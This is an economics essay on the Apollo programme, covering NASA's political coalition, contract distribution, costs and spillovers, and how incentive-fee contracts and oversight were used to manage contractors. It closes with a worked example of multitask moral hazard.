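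The drawback of a fixed date was cost. NASA's managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked, so that if two were fixed, only the third could vary. As American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* explains, Kennedy had set the schedule and crew safety determined the reliability, so Apollo cost far more than a slower programme might have. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, quotes Kennedy warning Congress that the course would "carry very heavy costs" and that if the country was unwilling to bear them, it should decide so that year.

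### What each partner gained

Lambright argues in *Managing America to the Moon* that the 1961 consensus behind Apollo passed quickly, and that NASA's leaders reached the Moon by building a coalition while that consensus lasted. Before Kennedy's announcement, Webb had warned Johnson that the programme would need political support for the whole decade. By the end of 1961 NASA had picked Boeing, North American and Douglas to build the three stages of the Saturn rocket, North American to build the spacecraft, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design the guidance system.

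Those contracts soon gave many people a stake in the outcome. NASA's staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. The number of contractor employees working on NASA projects grew from fewer than 40,000 to 376,700 in 1965. At the peak, about 400,000 people in government, industry and universities took part, and Webb often pointed out that 90–95% of NASA's Apollo work was done outside government.

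*The president* got a bold answer to the Soviet Union, but this made him depend on NASA's success, just as NASA depended on his support. Webb took advantage of this. When Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that NASA's plan to have two spacecraft meet in orbit around the Moon was too risky, Kennedy sided with Webb. He backed Webb again when Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's crewed flights, took a dispute over extra money for Apollo to the press. Johnson, who became president in November 1963, cared more about the Great Society, his programme of social reform. Webb told him that Apollo was part of it, because space money would improve education and develop poorer regions. Webb also lobbied for the Civil Rights bill of 1964 as a favour to Johnson, who supported NASA in return.

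*Members of Congress* got jobs and construction at home. NASA put its new Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston, the home of Albert Thomas, whose House subcommittee decided NASA's appropriations. Another Texan, Olin Teague, chaired the subcommittee that oversaw NASA. A NASA history of the Houston centre describes how closely he watched the agency's spending in Texas, with records broken down by city.

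NASA's Sustaining University Program gave universities research money and doctoral fellowships. Critics had complained that NASA was drawing scientists and engineers away from other important work, and the fellowships addressed this by training more of them. They also tied possible opponents to the agency at a modest price. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, puts the share of NASA's direct procurement that went to educational institutions at about 3%. The programme probably made NASA's critics quieter, but it is less certain that it won them over. Lambright writes that the scientific community was never enthusiastic about Apollo, and scientists went on objecting that it was mostly engineering.

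*NASA's centres* got buildings, staff and authority over large contractors. In exchange, their engineers gave up much of the hands-on work they enjoyed, and headquarters had to push them into managing contracts. *The Defense Department* was a partner and a rival. Secretary Robert McNamara wanted control of Gemini, the two-man flights on which NASA practised docking in orbit before Apollo. Webb refused, but he let Gemini carry military experiments. The department gave NASA logistical help and several senior managers, including the Air Force general Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo.

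The coalition faced its worst test in January 1967, when a fire in an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad killed three astronauts. Johnson let NASA investigate itself, and Congress agreed to wait for the report, which blamed the agency and North American for careless engineering. Members of Congress then asked whether the hurry to reach the Moon had led to shortcuts. Webb tried to keep them out of his dealings with North American and lost much of his credibility. But Margaret Chase Smith, the most influential Republican on the Senate space committee, stood by him, and the inquiry faded by summer.

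Rivalry still influenced decisions late in the programme. In 1968 the lunar lander was behind schedule, and American officials had secret evidence that the Soviet Union might be preparing to send a crew around the Moon. That December NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon, on only the second crewed Apollo flight. The lander's delay alone might have justified the decision, but Lambright reports that George Low, who proposed the flight, and others also wanted to get there first.

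### Did NASA buy votes with contracts?

NASA's main contracts were concentrated in a few states. By Levine's figures, California received 42.7% of NASA's research and development money between the fiscal years 1962 and 1969, New York 10.2% and Louisiana 7.2%. Those three states received 60% of the money but had only 87 of the 435 seats in the House and 6 of the 100 in the Senate. If NASA had placed these contracts to win votes for as little money as possible, the money should have gone to many states.

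NASA maintained that it chose contractors by capability. Webb and a senior colleague argued that choosing by region would conflict with procurement law and could rule out the best company. Year after year Congress put a clause in NASA's authorisation act urging it to distribute research money more widely, which suggests that the agency was not already doing so to please Congress.

Kantor and Whalley (2023) provide better evidence because they measured capability without relying on NASA's judgement. In the working-paper version of *Moonshot*, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in them. NASA's contracting grew most in those places, so the companies that won the work tended to be where the skills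 already were.

Subcontracts spread the money further, because firms that held NASA's major contracts passed on 40–50% of the value to others. In fiscal year 1969, subcontracts on 58 major contracts came to $418 million, of which only $120 million (29%) stayed in the main contractor's state. If that year was typical, roughly a third of the value of the major contracts crossed a state line. Twelve states received more through subcontracts than through direct NASA contracts. North American alone passed more than $1.078 billion of its spacecraft money to subcontractors and suppliers. NASA's *CSM Subcontractors* lists the larger ones with their towns, from Lowell, Massachusetts, to Sacramento, California.

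A complicated spacecraft needs specialised parts from many suppliers, so some of this spread would have happened without any political motive. But NASA encouraged its contractors to subcontract widely, and Levine lists a "nationwide base of support" among NASA's reasons for spreading money as far as the work allowed.

The distribution between states also can't rule out favours to a few powerful people, since an agency with the right chairman's support doesn't need every vote. Houston is the obvious example. Lambright thinks NASA could justify the site on technical grounds and also gained an ally there. Both motives favoured Houston, so we can't tell from the choice which one decided it.

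Louisiana looks suspicious for a similar reason. Overton Brooks, a Louisiana congressman, chaired the House space committee, and in *Overton Brooks to the Vice President of the United States* (1961) he urged Johnson to pursue leadership in space. But he died that September, before most of the money arrived, and NASA's main site in Louisiana was a huge government-owned factory in New Orleans, at the other end of the state from his district.

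So capability explains most of where the large contracts went. Politics probably had more influence on where NASA put its own buildings and how hard it pushed contractors to find suppliers elsewhere.

### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

In September 1963 Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. A truce might have saved each country a great deal of money, as it can in any contest where spending affects only who wins.

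Kennedy's offer of a joint landing was a setback for the coalition. Without a race, it was hard to explain why the landing had to happen by 1970. Lambright writes that the offer helped members of Congress who already wanted to cut NASA's budget. Webb worked closely with Thomas to hold them off. The budget still rose that year, but by much less than NASA had requested. Congress also required NASA to get congressional consent before spending the money on a joint landing. The Soviet Union did not take up the idea, and Kennedy died two months later.

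The companies and centres had little to gain from a truce, even if it might have saved taxpayers money, because their rewards would have shrunk with the spending. A coalition held together by government contracts may therefore resist ending a contest even when ending it would benefit the country.

### The budget and the polls

By Kantor and Whalley's figures, NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966. It had fallen to 1.92% by 1970, and from 1975 to the end of the century it stayed between 0.75% and 1%. American Spacecraft gives a higher peak of 5.3% in 1965. Webb had stretched his early estimates so that NASA could finish Apollo even if Congress later gave it less than it asked for. In 1963 he projected that the agency would need more than $35 billion through 1970.

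The public was less keen than Congress. The historian Roger Launius reviewed the polls decades later and found that throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans said the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only around the time of the first landing, in July 1969.

Sadeh's figures in *Societal Impacts of the Apollo Program* do not show that Apollo helped to create confidence in the federal government, although he credits the programme's competence with doing so. Trust in government was above 70% in 1961 and between 55% and 60% during the crewed Apollo flights. The Vietnam War and the riots of those years could account for the fall, and trust might have fallen further without Apollo. In 1997, 85% of people in one survey rated the government very successful at exploring space, although many people had not wanted to pay for Apollo.

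Olson's theory may explain how a programme with such lukewarm support could last. Apollo cost about $130 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, or around $9 a year for fourteen years, and few people will organise to save $9. A district with a new space centre or a rocket factory, however, had thousands of jobs at stake. This is only a partial explanation, because plenty of programmes with concentrated benefits lose their funding, and Johnson's personal support also mattered a great deal.

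### What Apollo cost

Published totals range from about $19 billion to nearly $26 billion, mainly because some leave out the ground. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, went back through NASA's annual budget submissions and arrived at these figures:

| 1960–1973 | At the time ($ billion) | In 2025 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 8.1 | 99 |
| Rockets | 9.4 | 118 |
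| Development and operations | 3.1 | 32 |
| Ground facilities, salaries and overheads | 5.2 | 60.5 |
| Apollo in total | 25.8 | 309 |
| Apollo with Gemini and the robotic Moon probes | 28 | 338 |

The familiar figure of about $20 billion covers only the first three rows. Dreier includes the facilities because Apollo could not have flown without its launch site and mission control, and this brings the total within 1.6% of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. The conversion to 2025 dollars is rougher because it depends on the choice of index. Dreier used NASA's index for aerospace projects, and a consumer price index would give a different figure.

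### Did the spending make places richer?

Webb promised Johnson that space money would transform local economies. Kantor and Whalley tested this by following manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. They compared industries that had specialised in space-related technology before Sputnik with those that had not. NASA's spending and the growth that followed should show up in the first group.

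*Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by roughly 35–50% relative to the rest. But other industries in the same county did not grow faster, and neither did neighbouring counties. The favoured firms hired more people and produced more without becoming noticeably more productive. Each dollar NASA spent added only about 30 cents to output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

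The 2023 working paper put the gain at about $1.60 per dollar, close to the effect of ordinary government spending, and called the economic effects "meaningful". The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) calls them "only modest". The published result deserves more weight, but a change of that size suggests that the result depends heavily on method. The study also covers only manufacturing, so it misses any gains from universities, NASA's own laboratories and industries abroad.

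Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined and sped up existing technologies and added little basic knowledge. That is disappointing for a growth policy, but it may have helped hold the coalition together, because the gains went to the firms and places that NASA paid and did not spread to others.

### Did prestige crowd out better uses?

Apollo's critics thought the country could have spent the money better, and they had a reasonable argument when it came to NASA's other projects. In 1961 von Braun had advised picking a few goals and putting the rest of the space programme on the "back burner". Levine lists a Mars mission and a solar observatory among the projects that NASA cancelled or delayed for lack of money, and says that in some cases the agency sacrificed projects to Apollo. But Webb refused when Holmes wanted another $400 million for Apollo, because the money would have had to come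 out of robotic space science.

There is less evidence that Apollo displaced spending outside NASA. Medicare and much of the rest of the Great Society became law in 1965, the year NASA's appropriation peaked, so Apollo did not prevent them. From 1966 onwards, social programmes and the Vietnam War seem to have taken money and attention from space. Nobody can know whether, without Apollo, Congress would have spent the money on schools or on something less useful than the space programme.

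The value of Apollo's prestige is harder to judge. Kantor and Whalley's lower estimate implies that ordinary government spending would have raised output more than Apollo did, so the case for the programme has to rest on the value of the landing itself. Whalley makes the same point, and thinks people should judge other mission-led programmes in the same way. Sadeh reports that more people abroad came to recognise American achievements in space, but concedes that the concrete political effect of such prestige is uncertain. Much of the prestige the United States gained was also prestige the Soviet Union lost, so the world as a whole gained less than the United States did. Everybody gained the knowledge and techniques, though the Soviet effort duplicated some of them.

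### After the race was won

Support for Apollo began to decline before the Moon landing. NASA's budget started to fall in 1966, when Gemini was going well, the Soviet programme seemed to be in trouble and an American win looked likely, so there was less reason to spend. The budget also fell partly because the heaviest construction was over. NASA spent $2.2 billion on new facilities during the decade, 90% of it before 1966.

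Apollo kept its money, but the decline hurt the programmes meant to follow it, since Johnson kept putting off decisions about a space station or a flight to Mars. Webb wrote in 1982 that even his strongest supporters had warned him not to commit NASA to another large programme, because he would lose the margin of support he needed to finish Apollo. He therefore could not build a second coalition while the first was still at work. By the time he might have, Congress had other priorities and many of the contracts were running out.

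The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and the last Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975 to dock with a Soviet one. NASA's buying power in the 1970s was about a third of its peak. Richard Nixon, who took office six months before the first landing, approved the Space Shuttle in 1972 as the smallest crewed programme that would keep the agency going. Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, has received an average of about $6 billion a year since 2017. Apollo's funding reached about $42 billion a year in comparable dollars.

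## How Apollo's contractors were paid

Congress funded Apollo, but private companies did most of the work, so NASA faced the usual problem of a principal who hires an agent. NASA wanted rockets and spacecraft that worked, on time and at a reasonable cost. The companies wanted that too, but they also wanted profits, steady work for their engineers and an advantage in winning the next contract. NASA could easily see what a company had spent, but had a much harder time telling whether the spending had been necessary.

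### Why the first contracts repaid every cost

NASA began with *cost-plus-fixed-fee* contracts, in which the buyer repays all allowed costs and adds a fee set in advance. If the job costs three times the estimate, the buyer pays the difference and the company still gets its fee. Federal agencies were supposed to advertise for bids and take the lowest, but as Levine explains, that suits only products the buyer can describe exactly, and in 1962 nobody could describe a lunar lander that way.

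NASA and Grumman, the New York aircraft maker that built the lunar module, both knew little when they negotiated the contract. Grumman's negotiators thought they would build the lander they had proposed, while NASA expected them to start by redesigning it item by item. Thomas Kelly, one of Grumman's team, later called this "an example of ignorance in action", according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the Apollo spacecraft. The two sides settled on $385 million, including a fee of just over $25 million.

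Requirements also changed after companies had signed. The required firing time of the J-2 engine, which powered the Saturn V's upper stages, rose from 250 seconds to more than 500. Military projects had the same trouble. Belden (1969), in *Defense Procurement Outcomes in the Incentive Contract Environment*, cites a study of 12 weapon systems whose development cost, on average, 220% more than the first estimate. A fixed price on a job like that could bankrupt a company. Unless the price included a large margin for bad luck, few companies would have signed, so the contract would have failed the participation constraint.

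The drawback was that the fee did not depend on how well the company performed. Levine argues that a company had more reason to focus on winning a contract, often with a low bid, than on managing it.

### The incentive-fee formula

A *cost-plus-incentive-fee* contract keeps most of the protection but makes the company share in savings and overruns. The buyer still repays allowed costs, and the fee follows a formula:

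fee = target fee + share × (target cost − actual cost),

within a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the target cost is 100, the target fee is 7, and the company's share is 20%. If the work costs 110, the fee falls to 5. If it costs 90, the fee rises to 9. The table adds a floor of 3 and a ceiling of 11.

| Actual cost | Fixed fee | Incentive fee | Buyer pays in total under the incentive contract |
|---|---|---|---|
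| 70 | 7 | 11 | 81 |
| 90 | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 | 107 |
| 110 | 7 | 5 | 115 |
| 130 | 7 | 3 | 133 |

When the cost is between 80 and 120, the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar it saves. Outside that range the fee stays the same, so the company neither gains nor loses from the next dollar. A fixed-fee contract uses the same formula with a share of zero, and a fixed-price contract uses it with a share of 100% and no limits.

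A share of 20% is a weak incentive. If a company could save 10 by laying off engineers, its fee would rise by only 2, and keeping them for the next bid might well be worth more than that to the company. The formula also rewards a company for negotiating a high target. If the company knows the work will cost 100 but gets NASA to accept a target of 110, it collects a fee of 9 without saving anything. The regulator had the same problem with the factory's emissions, where the party with the information gained by misstating it.

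Most of NASA's large incentive contracts also raised or lowered the fee according to delivery dates and technical performance. Because the company bears only a fifth of any extra cost, a bonus for early delivery needs to be much smaller than the benefit to NASA. Suppose early delivery is worth $10 million to NASA. A bonus of $2 million is enough to make the company spend up to $10 million on hurrying. A bonus of $10 million would make it worth the company's while to spend up to $50 million, most of it NASA's money.

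Incentive contracts are simplest when one number can measure what the buyer wants. In 1908 the Wright brothers agreed to sell the US Army a flying machine for $25,000, plus or minus $2,500 for each mile per hour above or below 40. It flew at over 42, so they received an extra $5,000. No single number could measure everything NASA wanted from a Moon rocket.

### Why NASA converted its contracts

The push came partly from the Defense Department, where Robert McNamara was trying to get rid of fixed-fee contracts. By Belden's figures, their share of military contract awards fell from about a third in fiscal year 1962 to under a tenth in 1965. McNamara's department claimed to save ten cents on every dollar it switched away from them. Belden found no basis for that figure, and when a congressman challenged it, a Defense official conceded that nobody could prove it either way.

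In February 1963 NASA's headquarters encouraged its centres to write incentives into their contracts, and in November it told them to use substantially fewer fixed-fee contracts. NASA issued one incentive contract in fiscal year 1961 and 34 in 1964, and by mid-1966 it was managing about 200. By then most of the big Apollo contracts were several years old, so NASA had to renegotiate them while the companies were building the hardware. Critics objected that the talks tied up engineers who should have been working on the spacecraft.

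George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed flights from 1963, told the centres to put schedule first, then cost, then performance. He thought the only way to hold down costs was to stay on schedule, because a delay meant paying thousands of people for longer. Members of his management council added that a company that stood to earn a delivery bonus would insist on clear specifications, which would force NASA's engineers to make up their minds.

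### Bonuses for early rocket stages

Putting schedule first was costly for NASA on the Saturn V rocket. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Boeing's contract for the first stage and Douglas's for the third. It found that NASA had offered $26.2 million for early delivery without needing to.

Boeing could earn $20.8 million for delivering eight first stages six weeks ahead of schedule, and Douglas $5.4 million for delivering six third stages about a month ahead. Delivery on the agreed date earned nothing extra, and late delivery brought a penalty. In the end Boeing earned about $7.4 million and Douglas about $4.1 million.

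Boeing's target fee was about $25 million and its maximum about $46 million, and schedule bonuses alone could make up the difference. Boeing could therefore earn the maximum without beating its cost target or exceeding any performance goal, and once it had, it would have gained nothing by saving money. Douglas could earn its maximum fee only by delivering early, saving money and exceeding its performance targets.

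Early in 1965 NASA had also put back the delivery dates, by as much as seven months for the later rockets, so that engineers could use what they learned from the first flights. NASA and the companies expected the delay to add between $22 million and $33 million to the cost of the two contracts. Months later NASA offered bonuses to undo part of the delay. About $15.3 million of the bonuses was for stages that, according to a 1964 NASA review, the companies could have delivered on the earlier dates.

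NASA could not assemble a Saturn V without its second stage, which North American was building. A NASA team that inspected the company's work in late 1965, during the negotiations with Boeing and Douglas, concluded that manufacturing was at least five months behind. The first four of these stages arrived six to eight months late. The three companies were like partners whose joint output depends on the lowest of their efforts, so paying Boeing and Douglas to work even faster produced nothing that NASA could use.

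The third stage could reach the launch site in Florida early without a bonus. NASA's schedule allowed four weeks to ship it there by sea, but in April 1966 NASA started flying it in about a day, in a converted cargo aircraft called the Super Guppy. Two months later, headquarters approved the contract that paid Douglas to finish the stages about four weeks sooner.

NASA then had no immediate use for the early stages. It paid Boeing about $6.4 million for the third and fourth Saturn V first stages, which sat in storage for about 9 and 13 months. Douglas earned about $2 million for two stages that were due to spend five to six months in storage. In 1967 NASA asked Boeing to accept a slower schedule, which meant cancelling the bonuses Boeing had not yet earned. Boeing agreed on condition that the change would not leave it worse off, and NASA raised its target cost by $22 million, raised its target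 fee by $1.5 million and let it earn more for saving money.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed these contracts, had proposed a more sensible scheme that paid a full bonus for delivery on time and nothing extra for early delivery, with a maximum of $12.9 million for the two contracts. Headquarters told Marshall to pay for early delivery. Some Marshall officials had doubts about the emphasis on schedule, but GAO found no evidence that they had told headquarters. So headquarters had an agency problem within NASA as well as with its contractors.

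### NASA's reply and the change of policy

NASA rejected the criticism. Its officials said that the programme had slipped by a year between 1962 and 1964, but had kept to schedule for two years after the new schedule and the incentives were introduced. They were planning to launch some rockets one or two months early when the launch-pad fire of January 1967 halted crewed flights. They also said that the second stage had been catching up. By February 1966 North American expected the first one it built to be 2 weeks late instead of 22, though Marshall called the company's recovery plan highly optimistic. Nobody yet had enough experience with the Super Guppy to rely on it. NASA wanted spare time in case something went wrong, and it maintained that the bonuses had lowered the total cost of the programme. Boeing and Douglas, which had received the bonuses, also defended schedule incentives.

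The storage bills are weak evidence against NASA, since nobody could have foreseen the fire. The slow second stage is much stronger evidence, because NASA's managers knew about it during the negotiations. I find it hard to see why the stages already in what the Apollo office called "good shape" would most need spare time. NASA also gave the auditors no records to show that the bonuses had cut costs, and it had a cheaper way to get its spare time. The manager of the instrument unit, the ring of guidance equipment on top of the third stage, kept its contractor on the old, tighter schedule until October 1966 to keep up the pressure.

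NASA changed its policy before the auditors had finished. In July 1966 Mueller told Marshall to stress cost in the contracts for the next batch of first and third stages, and those contracts penalised late delivery but paid nothing for early delivery. In October 1969 NASA and the Defense Department issued a joint guide that drew on more than 5,000 incentive contracts. It advised against rewarding early delivery in most cases, because an early product is usually of no use to the government and may cost money to keep. Where a schedule incentive was necessary, the guide generally favoured penalties alone. Companies already had some reason to deliver on time, because delays raise costs, which cuts the fee, and because no company wants a record of late delivery.

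### Surveyor and Lunar Orbiter

NASA's robotic Moon programme offers a tempting comparison between the two kinds of contract. Both projects gathered information for Apollo, and NASA paid for them in different ways. *Unmanned Space Project Management* gives the figures:

| | Surveyor | Lunar Orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Land on the Moon and send back data | Photograph the Moon from orbit |
| Main contractor | Hughes Aircraft | Boeing |
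| Contract | Fixed fee until the day before the first launch | Incentive fee from the start |
| Contract cost when signed | $67 million | $84 million |
| Final contract cost | $365 million | $144 million |
| Final cost as a multiple of the first | 5.4 | 1.7 |

The contract was only one of many differences between the projects. Lunar Orbiter started about three years later, with managers who had learned from Surveyor's mistakes. It had one purpose, which barely changed, and its designers used previously flown equipment wherever they could. Surveyor had the harder task of landing gently on the Moon rather than flying round it. Its designers had to leave room for any combination of some 30 scientific experiments, most of which kept changing, and fit the lander to Centaur, a new rocket stage that had serious problems of its own.

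The organisations also differed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which supervised Surveyor, preferred to build its own spacecraft and gave the project a small staff and little priority until headquarters intervened. Hughes reorganised its Surveyor team about every six months. Langley Research Center, which supervised Lunar Orbiter, accepted the job only after careful thought, and some of its best people asked to join. Boeing brought in experienced managers from two projects that had just ended. Boeing's representatives gave less credit to the incentive fee than to the company's determination to succeed in its first space project. Two of its major subcontractors, Eastman Kodak and RCA, refused incentive contracts as too risky and worked for fixed fees throughout.

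Part of Surveyor's cost growth came from work that NASA added or changed, which no fee formula could have prevented. Belden, whose thesis covers 834 defence contracts, separates this kind of growth from overruns on the work originally agreed. The totals for Surveyor and Lunar Orbiter combine the two, so they can't show how well either company controlled its costs.

Surveyor's conversion also came too late to explain much of its final cost, since the design was finished and the first lander was ready to fly. But it may have helped in other ways. The laboratory had fallen so far behind in recording changes that its contract staff needed about a year of intensive work to catch up. The two sides then agreed on where the contract stood, for the first time in several years. Hughes's senior managers gave the project closer attention, and the company earned several million dollars more than the minimum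 it had expected under the old contract. Part of the benefit seems to have come from writing down the work Hughes still had to do, which NASA could have asked for without changing the fee.

### Converting the lunar module contract

Grumman's contract was one of the hardest to convert to incentive terms. By 1965 the lunar module was late, and its yearly cost had grown from $135 million in fiscal year 1964 to an estimated $350 million for 1966, just as Congress was tightening NASA's budget. NASA's centre in Houston decided that Grumman should stand to lose money if it performed poorly.

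NASA and Grumman first had to agree on a price for all the changes that NASA had already ordered. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a joint review began in March and ended in deadlock in April, and three more weeks of talks also failed. In June Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston centre, and Grumman's president discussed the impasse and put off the conversion. Houston then imposed a management plan and limited Grumman's spending to $78 million, less than the review's estimate of the cost. The talks would resume if Grumman stayed within the limit for a quarter.

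Grumman used the time to move its own subcontractors to incentive contracts. It sent in a new proposal in September, and the two sides finished negotiating in December. The contract that NASA announced in February 1966 ran through 1969 at a cost of $1.42 billion, more than three and a half times the original figure.

The new incentives could not undo the earlier cost growth, because NASA had included it in the new target. The lunar module was still behind schedule in 1968, though we don't know how late or expensive it would have been under the old contract. The spending limit may have mattered as much as the fee, because it gave Grumman an immediate reason to control its costs.

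### Engineers who could judge the work

As well as using fees, NASA tried to reduce moral hazard directly by employing people who could tell good work from bad. In 1962 a presidential task force led by the budget director, David Bell, and including Webb, warned that contracting out had weakened the government's own ability to do research. It concluded that full-time officials must decide what work to do, when, by whom and at what cost, and that they needed their own laboratories in order to be sophisticated buyers.

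Wernher von Braun, who directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wanted its engineers to have "dirty hands", so Marshall's own workshops built the first stages for the first two Saturn V flights before Boeing built the rest. As *Managing Saturn* describes, he read one-page notes from his managers every week and wrote questions in the margins. In 1967 he noticed a pressure reading from an engine test and asked whether it meant the second stage could fly with less pressure in its hydrogen tank. A contractor who knows that the customer reads test results this closely is less able to hide or exaggerate a problem.

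Marshall also put a resident manager with a small staff in each main contractor's plant, who spoke with the centre in Alabama every day and could make some decisions on the spot. Marshall's managers called this approach "contractor penetration". When they decided that Douglas had organised its rocket tests badly, they made the company turn its Sacramento test site into a separate unit that reported to senior management. The contractors disliked the approach at first, and one executive recalled that the Air Force had left them alone far more. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, thought that looser supervision had often worked out badly.

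Close supervision conflicts with the purpose of incentive fees, which are supposed to let the buyer supervise less. A company that has to follow instructions from NASA's engineers can reasonably refuse responsibility for the resulting costs.

### Hiring firms to check other firms

NASA's own staff could not check everything, so headquarters hired three companies to help:

| Company | Main job | Cost to NASA |
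|---|---|---|
| Bellcomm, set up by the telephone company AT&T in 1962 | Work out what each lunar mission required of the rocket and spacecraft | About $91 million by 1972 |
| General Electric | Test and check equipment before flight | About $670 million by mid-1968 |
| Boeing, from 1967 | Check that rocket and spacecraft would work together | About $52 million by mid-1968 |

An inspector that also sells parts has a reason to overlook faults in its own and find them in a rival's. NASA therefore wrote a "hardware ban" into some of these contracts. General Electric could not be a main contractor, or a direct subcontractor to one, for any stage of the Apollo rockets or spacecraft, although it could build much of its own test equipment. Bellcomm made no hardware and worked only for NASA. Boeing was an exception, since it built the Saturn V's first stage and also had to judge how the stages and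 the spacecraft fitted together. NASA limited it to giving advice and did not let it supervise other companies. NASA had first planned to give Boeing's inspection job to North American, but changed its mind after the Apollo 1 fire.

The checkers found real problems. Boeing, for example, searched the spacecraft's wiring for accidental electrical paths, a job Houston had long wanted done but had no one to spare for. The centres still resented some of the help. One General Electric official said people in Houston regarded the company's staff as spies for headquarters. In 1968 Gilruth complained that Houston had come to depend too much on outside engineers and should have had more of its own, the weakness Bell's task force had warned about.

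### Choice of supplier and future business

NASA also tried to avoid depending on any one company. It chose Douglas over Convair to build an upper stage for an early Saturn rocket, although Convair had bid $5.44 million less. It did so partly because Convair already had experience with liquid hydrogen and might otherwise have been the only company with it. It later gave the Saturn V's second stage to North American instead of Douglas, so that three companies would know how to work with liquid hydrogen. NASA chose Boeing to build Lunar Orbiter, although Boeing's bid was the highest of five, because NASA liked its technical plan and managers and wanted another company in the spacecraft business.

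These choices kept future competitions open but made contracts somewhat more expensive. They could do little about contracts already under way, because replacing a company halfway through would have delayed the work by years. By 1968 NASA was awarding about a third of the money it paid to business without competition, much of it for further work by companies that had already won contracts. Apollo's spacecraft were so unusual that experienced firms had a large advantage.

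The companies still had reason to worry about their reputations. NASA and the Defense Department bought from many of the same firms, so a failure on Apollo could hurt a company's chances of winning other contracts, much as cheating in a repeated game hurts a player in later rounds. Crewed flights also brought intense publicity. North American lost the checking contract after the fire, although it kept its work on the spacecraft. This pressure probably weakened as Apollo wound down, because a company that expects no more orders has less to lose. Grumman practically left the space business after the lunar module.

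### Did the incentive contracts work?

NASA hired the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton to study its incentive contracts. Their 1966 report covered 15 contracts worth $1.5 billion, 62% of the initial value of NASA's incentive contracts. According to Levine, they concluded that incentive contracts, if NASA used them properly, were better than fixed fees at getting work delivered on time and to specification. These contracts cost no more to run, and they made both sides define the work better. But the consultants found little connection between the incentives and how hard the contractors tried. Companies usually cared more about winning new business or further orders and, on crewed flights, about the publicity. Incentives also led some contractors to ask for a higher fee, such as 8% instead of 7%, to cover the extra risk.

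The comparison would favour incentive contracts even if they had no effect on motivation, because NASA generally converted a contract once the company had solved the hardest problems and could estimate its costs. On the Saturn V, NASA converted the contracts for the first and third stages. It planned to convert the second-stage contract too, but that stage had so many problems that NASA kept it on a fixed fee and later added a small *award fee*, a payment based on NASA's judgement of North American's management. The first and third stages were in much better shape than the second, but they had been in better shape before their contracts were converted.

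The formula gives statistics on cost overruns a second weakness, because an overrun is the actual cost minus a target that the company helps to set. Irving Fisher, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1968 that higher targets might account for the smaller overruns on military incentive contracts. A fair test would require the cost of the same work under a fixed fee, and nobody had that figure for a one-off rocket or spacecraft.

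By 1966 NASA had settled on four conditions for a good incentive contract. The work should need no major breakthrough and no close technical direction from NASA, both sides should be able to estimate its cost, and the contractor should be almost completely free to do the job its own way. Most of Apollo failed at least one of these conditions for most of its life. Levine calls the contradiction between fixed targets and changing programmes insoluble. Incentive contracts' share of NASA's research and development awards fell from 68% in 1968 to 46% in 1970, as officials came to think that companies cared less about profit on a single contract than about survival or a place in a growing market.

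Levine accepts that incentive contracts helped, but he concludes of NASA's management methods that "there were no miraculous shortcuts to success". The evidence seems to support this. The fees were small compared with the cost of the work, and they probably made companies and NASA's engineers more careful about what they had agreed to do. But most of the control over quality came from people who understood the hardware and could inspect it in the factory.

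## How incentives drift away from the goal

NASA paid bonuses for early Saturn V stages that then sat in storage, but officials noticed within a year or so and changed the next contracts. Many arrangements go wrong more slowly, through *incentive drift*, a widening gap between what an arrangement rewards and what its designers wanted. This can happen when people simply respond to the rules, without cheating or sabotaging rivals as people do in some tournaments.

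Economists and auditors have described four main causes. People neglect work that nobody measures. They hold back when good results bring higher targets. They stop feeling an obligation once they can pay instead. And officials who judge the work can come to depend on the people they judge.

### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom returned to moral hazard in 1991 with Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They asked what an employer should do when a job has several parts and only some of them have measurable results.

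Suppose Hana makes valves and checks them. Her employer can count the valves but can't see how carefully she checks. It pays her *a* + *b* × (her effort on making), where *a* is a fixed wage and *b* is a bonus per unit of that effort. The burden on her of putting effort *x* into making and *y* into checking is *x*²/2 + *y*²/2 + *xy*/2. The last term means that the more she does of one task, the more tiring the other becomes. Her pride in her work is worth 1 to her for each unit of effort on either task.

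Hana does more of each task until the next unit costs her as much as it brings in, so 1 + *b* = *x* + *y*/2 for making and 1 = *y* + *x*/2 for checking. By the second equation, each extra unit of making reduces checking by half a unit. In the table, a unit of making is worth 1 to the employer. The total gain is the value of Hana's work plus her pride, minus the cost of her effort.

| Bonus *b* | Making | Checking | Total gain if checking is worth 1 | Total gain if checking is worth 2 |
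|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If making were Hana's whole job, the best bonus would be 1, the full value of a unit. Here that bonus does no better than a plain wage, because she stops checking altogether. The best bonus is the value of a unit of making minus the value of the half-unit of checking it displaces, which is 0.5 when a unit of checking is worth 1 and zero when it is worth 2. In the extreme case where Hana cares only about her total effort and not how she divides it, even a tiny bonus moves all of her effort to making. This may be one reason so many jobs pay a fixed wage even though part of the work is easy to count.

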